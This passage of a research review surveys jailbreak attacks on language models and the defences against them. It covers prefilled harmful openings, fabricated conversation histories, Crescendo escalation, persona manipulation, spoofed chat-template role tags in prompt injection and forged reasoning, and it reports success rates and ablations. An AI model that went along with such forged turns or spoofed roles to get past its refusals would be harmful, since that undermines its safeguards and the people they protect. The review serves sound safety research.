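*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why learning to imitate a refusal changes early tokens more than later ones. The training signal for each token shrinks as the model becomes more confident of that token. In the simplest case, the signal on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The later words of a refusal are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so the model learns less from them. But the proof assumes that p gets close to 1, and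 in the paper's measurements it levelled off at around 0.5, where the signal is still half its maximum. The argument therefore probably explains only part of the difference.

On this account, a prefill can work through ordinary continuation, without a new character. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this by blocking attention from the early part of an answer to the prefilled words. In a small Qwen base model, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left it at 64%. The prefill therefore strongly affected a model that has no Assistant character to displace. The model could still have inferred a willing speaker from the opening, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for character. It does show that a prefill can work even when there is no safety training to overcome.

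### Training on answers that turn back

The remedy that Qi and colleagues propose, recovery training, uses answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, often in the middle of a sentence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model saw only the request before the refusal. The other half, it also saw the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The training minimised

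0.2 × [−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × [−log P(original answer | harmless request)]

where k is the number of harmful tokens shown. The first term rewards the model only for the refusal, so it doesn't learn to write the harmful part. The second keeps its answers to ordinary requests from changing.

Lyu and colleagues later repeated the experiment on the same model with longer prefills. They always trained with 50 harmful tokens instead of varying the number, and compared the result with fine-tuning on ordinary refusals. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

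| Study | Harmful tokens prefilled | Without recovery training | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Qi and colleagues | 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Qi and colleagues | 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Qi and colleagues | 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 25 | 75.3 | 3.8 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 50 | 80.4 | 9.0 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 75 | 81.6 | 13.2 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 100 | 84.3 | 20.9 |

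The improvement is large, and Qi and colleagues' version reduced general helpfulness only slightly. The share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also cut the success rate of attack strings found by computer search from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench requests. But the protection weakens as the prefill gets longer, and Lyu and colleagues found a more basic gap.

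Researchers inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal already under way. A model fine-tuned only on ordinary refusals went on to give harmful answers 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the length of the piece. Recovery training reduced this to 18% to 34%, and training against this attack reduced it to 3% to 6%.

This fits poorly with G.'s formula, in which every token of a refusal counts as evidence that the Assistant is speaking. A short harmful fragment usually outweighed a long refusal, though the formula strongly favors the refusal. The latest words seem to matter far more than they would if all tokens counted equally. That extra weight works against the Assistant here, but it should also make a seeded character easier to dislodge.

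Newer training methods extend refusal further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which trains models in stages, reports that between token positions 20 and 100, its method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies the idea to written reasoning, where prefills had drawn a lot of harmful material from DeepSeek-R1 and similar models. Its method starts the model's reasoning with unsafe thoughts about harmful requests and overcautious thoughts about harmless ones, and trains the model to recover from both.

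### Discarding a bad start

A model trained to recover still leaves the harmful opening in its answer. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a team mostly at Meta trained models to write a reset token when an answer turned unsafe. Software then removes everything before the token from what the user sees, and the model starts again. The discarded text stays in the context, so it is still part of the model's input when it writes the new answer.

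When trained only to imitate examples of backtracking, Llama-3-8B reset on just 0.2% of harmful test requests. Also training it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, raised this to 49.9%. Prefill attacks then succeeded on 2.6% of requests, compared with 85.0% for a model trained on the same data without backtracking. For Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 11.6% with backtracking and 50.4% without. On harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first useful words, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. The models almost never reset during ordinary use.

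Backtracking worked less well against AutoDAN, an automated method that writes long jailbreak prompts resembling handmade ones. Llama reset on 84.5% of these prompts, but the attack still succeeded on 37.0%, so at least a fifth of the prompts must have produced a harmful answer even after a reset. With a prefill, the model almost always reset, and the new answer was nearly always safe.

One likely reason is that a reset stops the model's own words from influencing it but leaves the attacker's prompt in place. That would fit the experiment with Paul, whose description mattered much more than anything he had said. However, Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN's prompts may be too unlike the training data.

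*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that removes only the offending passage, using reinforcement learning to teach models how many tokens to take back. Attacks that put harmful text in the middle of an answer succeeded 68% to 81% of the time on the original models and 3% to 7% on the trained ones, with almost no change in scores on general benchmarks. On plain harmful requests, one model gave harmful answers 24% of the time before training and 1% after, but the trained model's rate rose to 18% when the researchers blocked the signal to backtrack. The trained model evidently still began many harmful answers, and most of the gain came from its ability to take them back.

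### Opening a new turn inside the answer

If safety training mainly affects the start of an assistant's turn, starting a new turn might bring the refusal back. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by inserting the markers that open an assistant's turn into an unfinished answer. In the version called rethinking, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, software pauses the answer at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the markers to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the answer continue.

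To get long harmful answers for the test, the team fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with everything, which gave them texts averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They used up to 2,500 tokens of these as prefills on nine open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss. These are the refusal rates, in percent, for Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens already in its answer:

| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
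|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | 47.0 |
| Rethinking | 90.8 | 79.2 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 |
| Probe at the markers | 100.0 | 99.7 |

The last row shows the method's other version, which passes the activations at the inserted markers to a linear probe instead of letting the model write anything. The probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. It stayed near 100% on every model and at every prefill length.

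Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also tried rethinking on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, by adding an almost empty assistant turn after the prefill. With this extra turn, the model refused at least 90% of AdvBench requests at every prefill length up to 2,500 tokens. Without it, the model refused fewer than a quarter after a 100-token prefill and at most about 15% after longer ones.

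False alarms were rare. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the rethinking method wrongly stopped at most 0.6% of Gemma-2-9B's answers, and the probe at most 1.8%. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, rethinking stopped 6.2% of answers and the probe 0.4%. A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate guard model needs nearly half a second for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Some harmful text can still reach the user before the next check, and anyone who controls a model's weights can switch off the checks or train away the refusals.

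### What a restored refusal says about the Assistant

The probe's near-perfect results are weak evidence about whether the Assistant is still available, because the classifier stops the answer whether or not the model would refuse. In DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, for example, the probe could detect harm in the activations almost every time, but rethinking restored refusals less reliably.

Rethinking is better evidence, because the model writes the refusal itself. If 2,500 harmful tokens had established a compliant character, that character should have persisted into the new turn, and longer prefills should have made refusal rarer. Neither happened on Claude Sonnet 4. The model could still return to the safe Assistant character, or at least to its habit of refusing at the start of a turn. The harmful text controlled the rest of the turn it appeared in but had little effect afterward.

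In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker's request also comes at the start of a new turn, but the model complies. The difference may be that a many-shot prompt contains hundreds of assistant turns that begin with compliance, from which the model learns how to begin its own. A single harmful answer, however long, gives it only one such example.

It is less clear that the markers work because they invoke the Assistant. Kwon got a prefilled model to refuse every request by replacing its internal state at the start of the answer with the average state from harmful prompts, but the average state from harmless prompts worked just as well. Any large enough disturbance may interrupt the continuation of the text and let the model fall back on refusing. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a probe detected harm more clearly with the markers than with a line break, but that comparison did not measure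 how often the model refused.

A smaller intervention also worked, but only early in the answer. When Kwon added a signal for harm to the activations over the first half of a short answer, the model refused 42% of the time, as often as when the signal covered the whole answer. When the signal covered only the second half, even at double strength, the model refused 6% of the time. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found that a brief reminder to think safely was usually enough if it came in the first one to three steps of a model's reasoning. In one model, these reminders cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 63.3% to 5.7%. Rethinking can work much later in an answer, perhaps because the markers let the model start again.

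Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked activations associated with refusal words and harm words between the request and the harmful continuation. Both signals weakened during the prefill. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal remained above that level. Once the model began writing its own text, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

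The defence records both signals just before the answer begins and pushes the refusal signal back up whenever it drops too far. It substantially reduced attack success on several small models, including Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, released in 2026. Because the defence adjusts only the refusal signal, it doesn't have to identify or remove a character.

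## Fabricated conversation histories

Fabricated conversation histories have worked as attacks on most of the models that researchers have tried. This is surprising because the model always answers the attacker's new message in a new turn. Models often start refusing again when software opens a new assistant turn in the middle of a harmful answer, even after thousands of harmful tokens.

### Why a model accepts a false past

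A language model has no memory of earlier requests, so the caller's software normally sends the whole conversation each time, including the assistant's turns. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) explains that many services work this way because storing every conversation is expensive. Unless a service limits edits to earlier turns, it will accept an invented history as readily as a real one.

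A chat interface normally assembles the history itself, so a user would have to fake the markers between turns to fabricate earlier ones. *The weakest model in the selector*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how harmful answers can enter the history without forgery. Some chat services let users switch models during a conversation, and a strong model then receives a history that includes any harmful answers a weaker one wrote.

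### One invented exchange on 18 models

Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft tested a very simple false history, which they call the Context Compliance Attack. In the invented turn, the assistant discusses a sensitive subject and offers to go further, and the user's next message accepts. They tested 18 models on 11 tasks, ranging from a rant full of swearing to instructions for a pipe bomb. They tried each task up to five times and checked the outputs by hand.

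Only the two Llama 2 models, the oldest in the test, resisted every task. OpenAI's o1 resisted five of the 11 tasks, o3-mini three and GPT-4.5 two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only the request for an explicit sexual scene, and both Llama 3.1 models resisted none. Most successful attacks worked on the first try.

Russinovich and Salem don't report what happened when they sent the same requests without a false history. A model might well write a profane rant about inflation or a story about a fight when asked directly. The results therefore show which models complied, but not how much the false history contributed.

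### The Dialogue Injection Attack

*Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested longer histories on ten models. In the continuation version, the history shows the assistant starting to comply, and the last message asks it to continue. This is in effect a prefill moved into an earlier turn. In the word-task version, the model does a harmless-looking word exercise before it answers, which delays the harmful part and keeps it out of the user's messages.

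These are the success rates, in percent, for a single try at each AdvBench request on eight of the models. The judge was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta:

| Model | Continuation | Word task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 46.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 | 27.9 |
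| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 52.8 |

With ten tries and some rewording between them, the attack reached a success rate of 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o. Another result for GPT-4o, a success rate of 52.8%, rose to 73.9% when scored with a newer version of Llama Guard.

Meng and colleagues compared their attack with four other jailbreaks but not with the same request sent alone. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' persona study, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3.7% of AdvBench requests without a persona, which is a rough estimate of the missing baseline. Although the two studies used different judges, the word-task version of the attack clearly raises GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers by a lot, while the continuation version may raise it only a little.

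On Llama-3.1-8B, simple prefilled openings worked for 90% of the AdvBench requests that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried. When the compliant opening was in an earlier turn instead, a single try never worked, although ten tries with rewording raised the success rate above 40%. Meng and colleagues suspect that Meta had trained the model against prefilling, but that can't be the whole explanation if ordinary prefills still worked so well. The new turn probably gave the model another chance to refuse.

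### Vows, complaints and warnings

Meng and colleagues also removed parts of the history one at a time. They took out a replacement system message that told the model always to answer, two invented exchanges in which the assistant vowed never to refuse, or an invented poor answer that the user criticised before asking for a better one. The table gives the success rate in percent:

| Version and model | Full history | No system message | No vows | No criticised answer |
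|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, Llama-3-8B | 57.1 | 1.0 | 36.5 | 14.4 |
| Continuation, Gemma-2-9B | 90.6 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 79.8 |
| Word task, Llama-2-7B | 46.7 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 11.3 |
| Word task, Llama-3-8B | 60.2 | 50.2 | 59.0 | 55.4 |
| Word task, Gemma-2-9B | 28.7 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 10.2 |

The vows describe a compliant character more directly than anything else in the history, but removing them changed the success rate by about a point or less in four of the five rows. The criticised answer mattered more than the vows in every row. Struppek and colleagues similarly found that prefills that started the task worked better than prefills that agreed to do it. In the remaining row, the attack depended almost entirely on the system message, much as Paul's character depended on his description.

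In *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that if invented compliance makes a model more likely to comply, its real refusals should make it more likely to refuse again. Their attack, GRAF, therefore edits the record of a real conversation with the target model as it proceeds. It drops exchanges that end in a refusal, and a second model removes safety warnings from the remaining answers.

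Tang and colleagues tested the editing separately on 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Success rose from 34% to 48% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78% to 82% on GPT-4o, but fell from 70% to 68% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average gain over six models was six points. When they added the editing to an attack that also replanned its later questions, success rose on all six models, again by about six points on average. With 50 requests, a single answer changes the success rate by two points, so only the overall direction is convincing. The second model also rephrased each answer, so the missing warnings may not explain the whole gain.

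A refusal in the history may help the model resist only if the assistant sticks to it, because refusals that were then corrected made Ma and colleagues' many-shot attack stronger.

Tang and colleagues also examined the activations of two Llama models. As the conversation grew longer, the models' internal representation of harmful requests moved slightly closer to that of harmless ones. A fabricated history might therefore work by making the request seem less harmful to the model, without changing the character that seems to be answering it.

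### Invented answers against an assigned personality

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, tried to change a model's personality instead of getting it to answer harmful requests. A system message gave each of eight models a personality, such as that of a highly agreeable tutor. The researchers then added questions from a personality inventory with invented answers that contradicted it. Finally, the model took a separate questionnaire that scored five broad traits from 1 to 5. They measured success as

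STIR = 100 × the average, over the targeted traits, of max(0, shift in the intended direction) / 4

STIR stands for Successful Trait Influence Rate. A move from one extreme to the other on every targeted trait scores 100, and a move in the wrong direction scores 0.

On one standard questionnaire, scores ranged from 45.0 for a model built for role-play to 95.6 for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 89.9. Unrelated filler never produced a score above 6.9. In a further test on four models, random answers to the same questions cut the score to between 10 and 40, and answers about a different trait produced scores between 1 and 10. The content of the invented answers evidently mattered, unlike in Kim and colleagues' tests, where harmless filler often worked better than harmful examples.

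These scores may not mean an almost complete change of character, because the final questionnaire closely resembled the invented examples and a model could score highly just by continuing the pattern. In a more realistic test, where the models acted as tutors, mental health assistants and customer-service agents, the score reached only about 30, even for the more vulnerable models. The invented answers were also in a user message, so the study doesn't test the effect of words in the assistant's own turn. It does show that contrary examples can partly override an instruction that is still in the context.

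Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, reports a stricter test of whether past answers convey a character. Each history consisted of nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies, with yes-or-no answers. Only the answers differed between histories. Mistral Small 24B usually assigned a higher probability to unsafe advice after answers from a model playing a misaligned character than after random answers.

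Since the questions had nothing to do with the advice, this is decent evidence that a model can infer something about a character from its past answers alone. But the effect may be small in practice. The experiment used the questions that best separated the two characters, and it measured probabilities, not the answers the model gave. The effect also reversed when the answers were collected without the persona instruction, which is hard to explain.

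### The same dialogue in three formats

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin et al., 2026) tested whether it matters that the invented words are in the assistant's turns. A language model wrote simulated conversations and improved them over up to 100 attempts per request. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for harm, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success. The attack succeeded on all 50 HarmBench requests for gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and on 90% for gpt-oss-120B. gpt-oss-120B was also the main judge, so it graded its own answers.

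The team then sent the same material in different formats. These are the average success rates over the four models, in percent:

| Format | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final request alone | 37.5 | 9.0 |
| Whole conversation in one user message | 73.5 | 29.0 |
| Separate turns | 97.5 | 90.0 |

Putting the words into separate turns added 24 points, or 61 under the stricter standard. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that models avoid contradicting what they seem to have agreed to. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of separate turns, because the search had selected conversations that worked in that format, and some of them would likely do worse in any other. Putting everything in one user message also moved the system message there, where a model may give it less weight.

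Part of the attack's success doesn't depend on the history. The larger gpt-oss model never gave a sufficiently harmful answer to the original requests, but it gave one 48% of the time when it received only the attack's final message. Presumably the attacker model had reworded the request to make it more acceptable.

The team also tested commercial models with 40 of the conversations that had worked best on gpt-oss-120B. The success rate was 90% on GPT-4o-mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's safety training. That is plausible, but conversations developed against Claude might work better on it, and an outside test can't distinguish the effects of training from those of any filters around the model. About a year earlier, Microsoft's attack had succeeded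 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten of 11 tasks, so this resistance may be fairly new.

### Turns the model really wrote

An attacker can also build a compliant history without inventing any of it. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, a gradual escalation attack in which the user starts with an innocent question related to the real goal. Each later message asks for a little more, usually by referring to something the model has just written, and the harmful material comes from the model's own answers.

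The team carried out the Crescendo attack by hand, with up to four attempts per task. It succeeded on all ten tasks against GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, and Gemini Ultra resisted only one. Llama 2 70B later resisted every task in the Context Compliance Attack. Its own earlier replies may have influenced it more than fabricated ones, but the Crescendo attackers could also adapt to its answers over several turns. When a model refused, they usually edited their message and tried again, which removed the refusal from the conversation history.

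Automated versions of Crescendo have done less well under strict judging. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested one on four open-weight models, where it succeeded on 56% to 78% of requests, but on only 8% to 24% when the answer had to score 5. Their simulated conversations reached 72% to 94% by the stricter standard, with the help of a long search guided by the judge's scores.

Tang and colleagues found an even larger gap between standards for success. Crescendo's average success rate was 96.7% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase, but 8.9% when they counted only answers that a judge model gave its top score. A model can build on its own earlier answers for many turns without reaching the attacker's goal. In one conversation meant to elicit how a minor could illegally buy a handgun, the model ended up explaining the legal penalties.

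### The same words from a different author

None of these attack studies keeps the text of a history constant and varies only who wrote it. Strictly speaking, that experiment is impossible with a single model, because the same text produces the same probabilities for the next answer whether the attacker or the model wrote it. Authorship can matter only through signs in the text, such as phrasing that the model would rarely use.

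G. and Lindsey avoided this problem by exchanging texts between models. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read its own answers and those of the other four. Every model's predictions had the lowest entropy, meaning they were most confident, when it read its own text. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) for models with about 70 billion weights and close to zero for models with about 2 billion. Llama's base version showed no such difference.

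This is good evidence that larger post-trained models respond to signs of their own authorship, but the experiment measured confidence rather than compliance. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on jailbreaks, for example by swapping Crescendo conversations between models and comparing the success rates.

Models can sometimes tell that an earlier turn is not theirs, but this is only weakly related to whether they go along with it. In one version of its experiment on harmless preferences, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* put a false answer in a complete earlier turn and then asked the model for a final choice. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked, claimed the false answer as its own. In another 4%, it recognised that the answer was not its own but still kept it. Across all the models and types of insertion, recognition and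 resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

A model's ability to recognize its own writing is harder to measure when the earlier turns are harmful. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the assistant's turns in 88% of conversations where the assistant had already taken misaligned actions, but the researchers had no genuine conversations of this kind for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful work than failures, whoever had done it. A model's denial that it wrote a harmful turn may therefore be a reaction to the turn's content.

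## Text that imitates a role

An attacker who can't edit a conversation's history can still type text that looks like one. In chat-template spoofing, the user's message includes text that imitates another speaker's turn, such as an answer from the assistant or an instruction from the system. The software correctly tags the whole message as the user's, whereas false earlier turns sent through a programming interface carry genuine assistant tags. The attack can therefore work only if the model treats some of the text as coming from a speaker other than the user. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and looked for it inside the network.

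### Real markers and typed ones

A model has enough information to distinguish a real role marker from text that imitates one. Most modern chat templates mark each turn with special tokens that only the software can insert. If a user types the same characters, the software splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the imitation differs from the real marker. The role name next to the last special token is therefore enough to identify the speaker. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a network with only two layers can follow this rule.

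Early attacks suggested that chatbots don't reliably distinguish real conversation turns from text that imitates them. In *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection*, Chen and Yao (2024) added an invented answer to a user's request, followed by an invented new request. GPT-4o carried out the new request 92.0% of the time and Qwen2.5 84.5%, which was 13 to 15 points more often than when the models were just told to ignore the original request (78.7% and 69.3%). False turns that labelled the two speakers with ordinary words, instead of imitating the model's chat template, worked 85.3% and 76.5% of the time. Chen and Yao had removed harmful requests from the test, so their results show that a false turn can redirect a model but don't show whether it can get past a refusal.

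In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed the real template instead, which open-weight models and some commercial interfaces allow. When they sent AdvBench requests without any role tags, harmful answers rose from 0% to 50.0% on Llama-3-8B and from 6.3% to 76.9% on GPT-3.5. Without tags, nothing marks the next words as the Assistant's. But when they replaced Llama's tags with OpenAI's, only 0.2% of Llama's answers were harmful. Llama evidently treated the unfamiliar format as a dialogue with an assistant, and the same flexibility may help imitation tags work.

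In another version of the attack, the user's text continued into the space for the assistant's answer, in effect prefilling it. A stock phrase of agreement placed there worked on 84.2% of requests to Llama-3-8B. Training Vicuna on examples of both attacks cut their success rates to 6.4% or less, but Vicuna's score on a conversation test fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues compare this to dropping from the level of the largest Llama 2 chat model to below that of the smallest.

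*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or other material that an AI agent reads. Wrapping the commands in imitation role tags raised the average success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on one benchmark and from 15.13% to 45.90% on another. The exact format can matter a great deal. On the second benchmark, GLM-4.5 obeyed 57.2% of commands wrapped in an imitation of its own template, but at most 0.3% of commands wrapped in an imitation of any of six other templates.

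### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues trained classifiers, called role probes, to read from a model's activations which speaker it attributed a passage to, because the model's answer doesn't show this. In ordinary conversations, each role's tag appears with a typical style. Users' turns are full of questions, and a model's reasoning sounds like analysis. A classifier trained on conversations could therefore learn to recognise either the tag or the style.

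To avoid this, the team took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each. They wrapped the copies in the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output (whatever an agent gets back from a search or another program). The copies had the same words, so only the tags could account for a consistent difference in activations. They then trained a linear classifier at each layer. It has a list of weights wᵣ and a constant bᵣ for each role r, and it turns the activations h at a token into probabilities:

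P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

The sum is over every role s. Training adjusts the weights until the role named by the tags gets a high probability. On new text, the probability of the reasoning role measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state inside reasoning tags.

Next, the team applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, including the model's reasoning. With the correct tags, the reasoning averaged 85% on the reasoning score, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. The reasoning still averaged 83% with no tags and 85% when the team tagged the entire conversation as the user's. Even with the user's tags, it scored only 2% as user text. Although the probe had learned from tags alone, it responded to style almost regardless of the tags.

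A larger test used 200 conversations and four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Users' messages scored 76% to 88% as user text even inside the tags for tool output. Ye and colleagues did not probe a larger model, and they note that gpt-oss-20b separates the reasoning role from the others unusually well.

They interpret the score as the model's perception of who is speaking, but this interpretation is less certain. Reasoning tags also indicate what kind of text to expect, and the probe may partly measure that expectation. A passage could sound like reasoning without the model treating it as its own reasoning. The argument therefore depends on whether the score is related to what the model does next.

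### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues had a second model write a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the rules permitted an answer. They put this forged reasoning in the user's message along with the harmful request. They tested the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without rewording after a failure. A judge model counted an answer as harmful only if it gave the information requested.

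Without the forged passage, the success rate was between 0% and 4% on all six OpenAI models tested. With it, the rate was over 80% on o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. The attack also worked on models from three Chinese developers, at rates of 74% to 92%. All of these models date from 2025. Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leading closed models could mostly resist the attack.

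The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Passages that gave absurd reasons for answering, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Style had a much larger effect. When the second model rewrote the passages in plainer language but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. Rewording can also make an argument less persuasive, but that can hardly explain the drop if absurd arguments work almost as well as plausible ones.

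The team also removed parts of the style separately. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b, in percent:

| Change to the forged passage | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 61 |
| Pronouns | 75 | 58 |
| Most characteristic phrase | 65 | 42 |
| Five most characteristic phrases | 60 | 42 |
| Sentence structure | 42 | 26 |
| All of the style | 20 | 10 |

The score and the success rate fall together, and replacing a single two-word phrase lowered the attack's success rate by 19 points. The starting rate is puzzling because it matches the average over all the models, while gpt-oss-20b had exceeded 80% in the main test.

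The unaltered forgeries scored higher as reasoning than the model's real reasoning (79% against 68%), presumably because they exaggerated its style. The score started low and rose through the passage. This resembles the gradual build-up of evidence in G.'s formula, except that here the evidence is about whether the text is the model's own reasoning rather than whether the speaker is a pirate.

Ye and colleagues then sorted 626 attempts by their reasoning score. The success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Comparing these groups largely repeats the earlier comparison, because half of the attempts used the original passages and half used the plainer ones. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the score for user text increased, and the link remained after controlling for which role the text claimed.

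None of this proves that the internal state causes the harmful answer, since style could affect the score and the answer separately. A probe can evidently read a distinction before that distinction has much influence on behaviour. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to tell whether a command was meant to be carried out or merely summarised. The model's activations already contained this distinction at layers where swapping the relevant component between prompts never changed which tool the model chose. A few layers later, the same swap changed the choice 82% to 98% of the time.

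A direct test would be to add the reasoning signal to a plainly worded forgery and see whether the model complies. Ye and colleagues measured activations without editing them, but *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a similar edit in a harmless guessing game. The model's part in the game depended on who had written a particular message. Most of the models tested played the part that matched the message's source, and editing their internal marker for that source shifted their behavior in the predicted direction. Models can thus act on an internal record of who wrote what, which makes the explanation for forged reasoning more plausible.

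### A mistake about who is speaking

On this explanation, the model is still speaking as the Assistant and hasn't adopted a bad character. Reasoning is useful only if a model acts on its own conclusions, so a model that mistakes the forged passage for its own reasoning has, in effect, already decided to answer.

Several details favour this reading over a seeded character. The passage imitates the model's voice and appeals to rules, which a villain would have no reason to do. Under G.'s formula, text that sounds like the Assistant should make a harmful answer less likely. Struppek and colleagues' most effective prefill against gpt-oss also imitated the model's reasoning, but it was in the model's own turn, whereas forged reasoning works from inside the user's message.

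Models also mistake one speaker for another when nobody is attacking them. Ye and colleagues describe a known fault in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and treats it as a genuine instruction in later turns. This can be dangerous in an agent that needs a person's permission to act, but the fault doesn't require a harmful character.

The character explanation can account for some of this. An assistant who accepts the colour of a shirt as grounds for explaining how to make cocaine isn't much like the usual Assistant, so perhaps the passage introduces a more gullible one. But a gullible assistant should also have accepted the same excuses in plainer language, and the models usually didn't. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model given gibberish strings is still simulating the Assistant, but doing it badly. That explanation seems to fit better here.

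The experiments covered only single answers, so they don't show whether the rest of the Assistant's behaviour stayed intact, as it should if the model merely misattributed a passage. Misattribution can't explain every jailbreak that involves a character, because a persona prompt openly asks the model to play someone else and can work even if the model knows who wrote the request.

### Style, structure and position

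Some results suggest that models use several cues to identify a passage's role, although Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides tags. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' invented conversations worked better as separate turns than in a single user message, which suggests that real tags have some effect. Position in the context also matters. Ye and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

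Edelman and colleagues tested style and structure separately by asking models who had sent a piece of text. One version used words typical of another speaker but no false markers. Another version put false markers around random web text, which gave no hint of the speaker. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made a mistake in the first version but often did in the second. GPT-5.4 was misled more often by the wording than by the markers. All the models made mistakes, so style alone doesn't fully explain them, at least in newer models.

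This probably happens because training gives a model little reason to learn the correct rule. In normal conversations, the wording, the apparent structure and the real special tokens all indicate the same speaker, so a model can do well by relying on any of them. Edelman and colleagues trained a tiny model to show how this might happen. After ordinary training, it relied on wording. Further training on misleading wording taught it to use structure instead, but it then accepted false markers as readily as real ones because that training had included no false markers.

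The results were similar for Qwen3.5-27B, which misleading wording and false markers had both fooled completely before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning against misleading wording helped slightly against some false markers, but not against those that imitated Qwen's own format. Fine-tuning against false markers didn't help against misleading wording.

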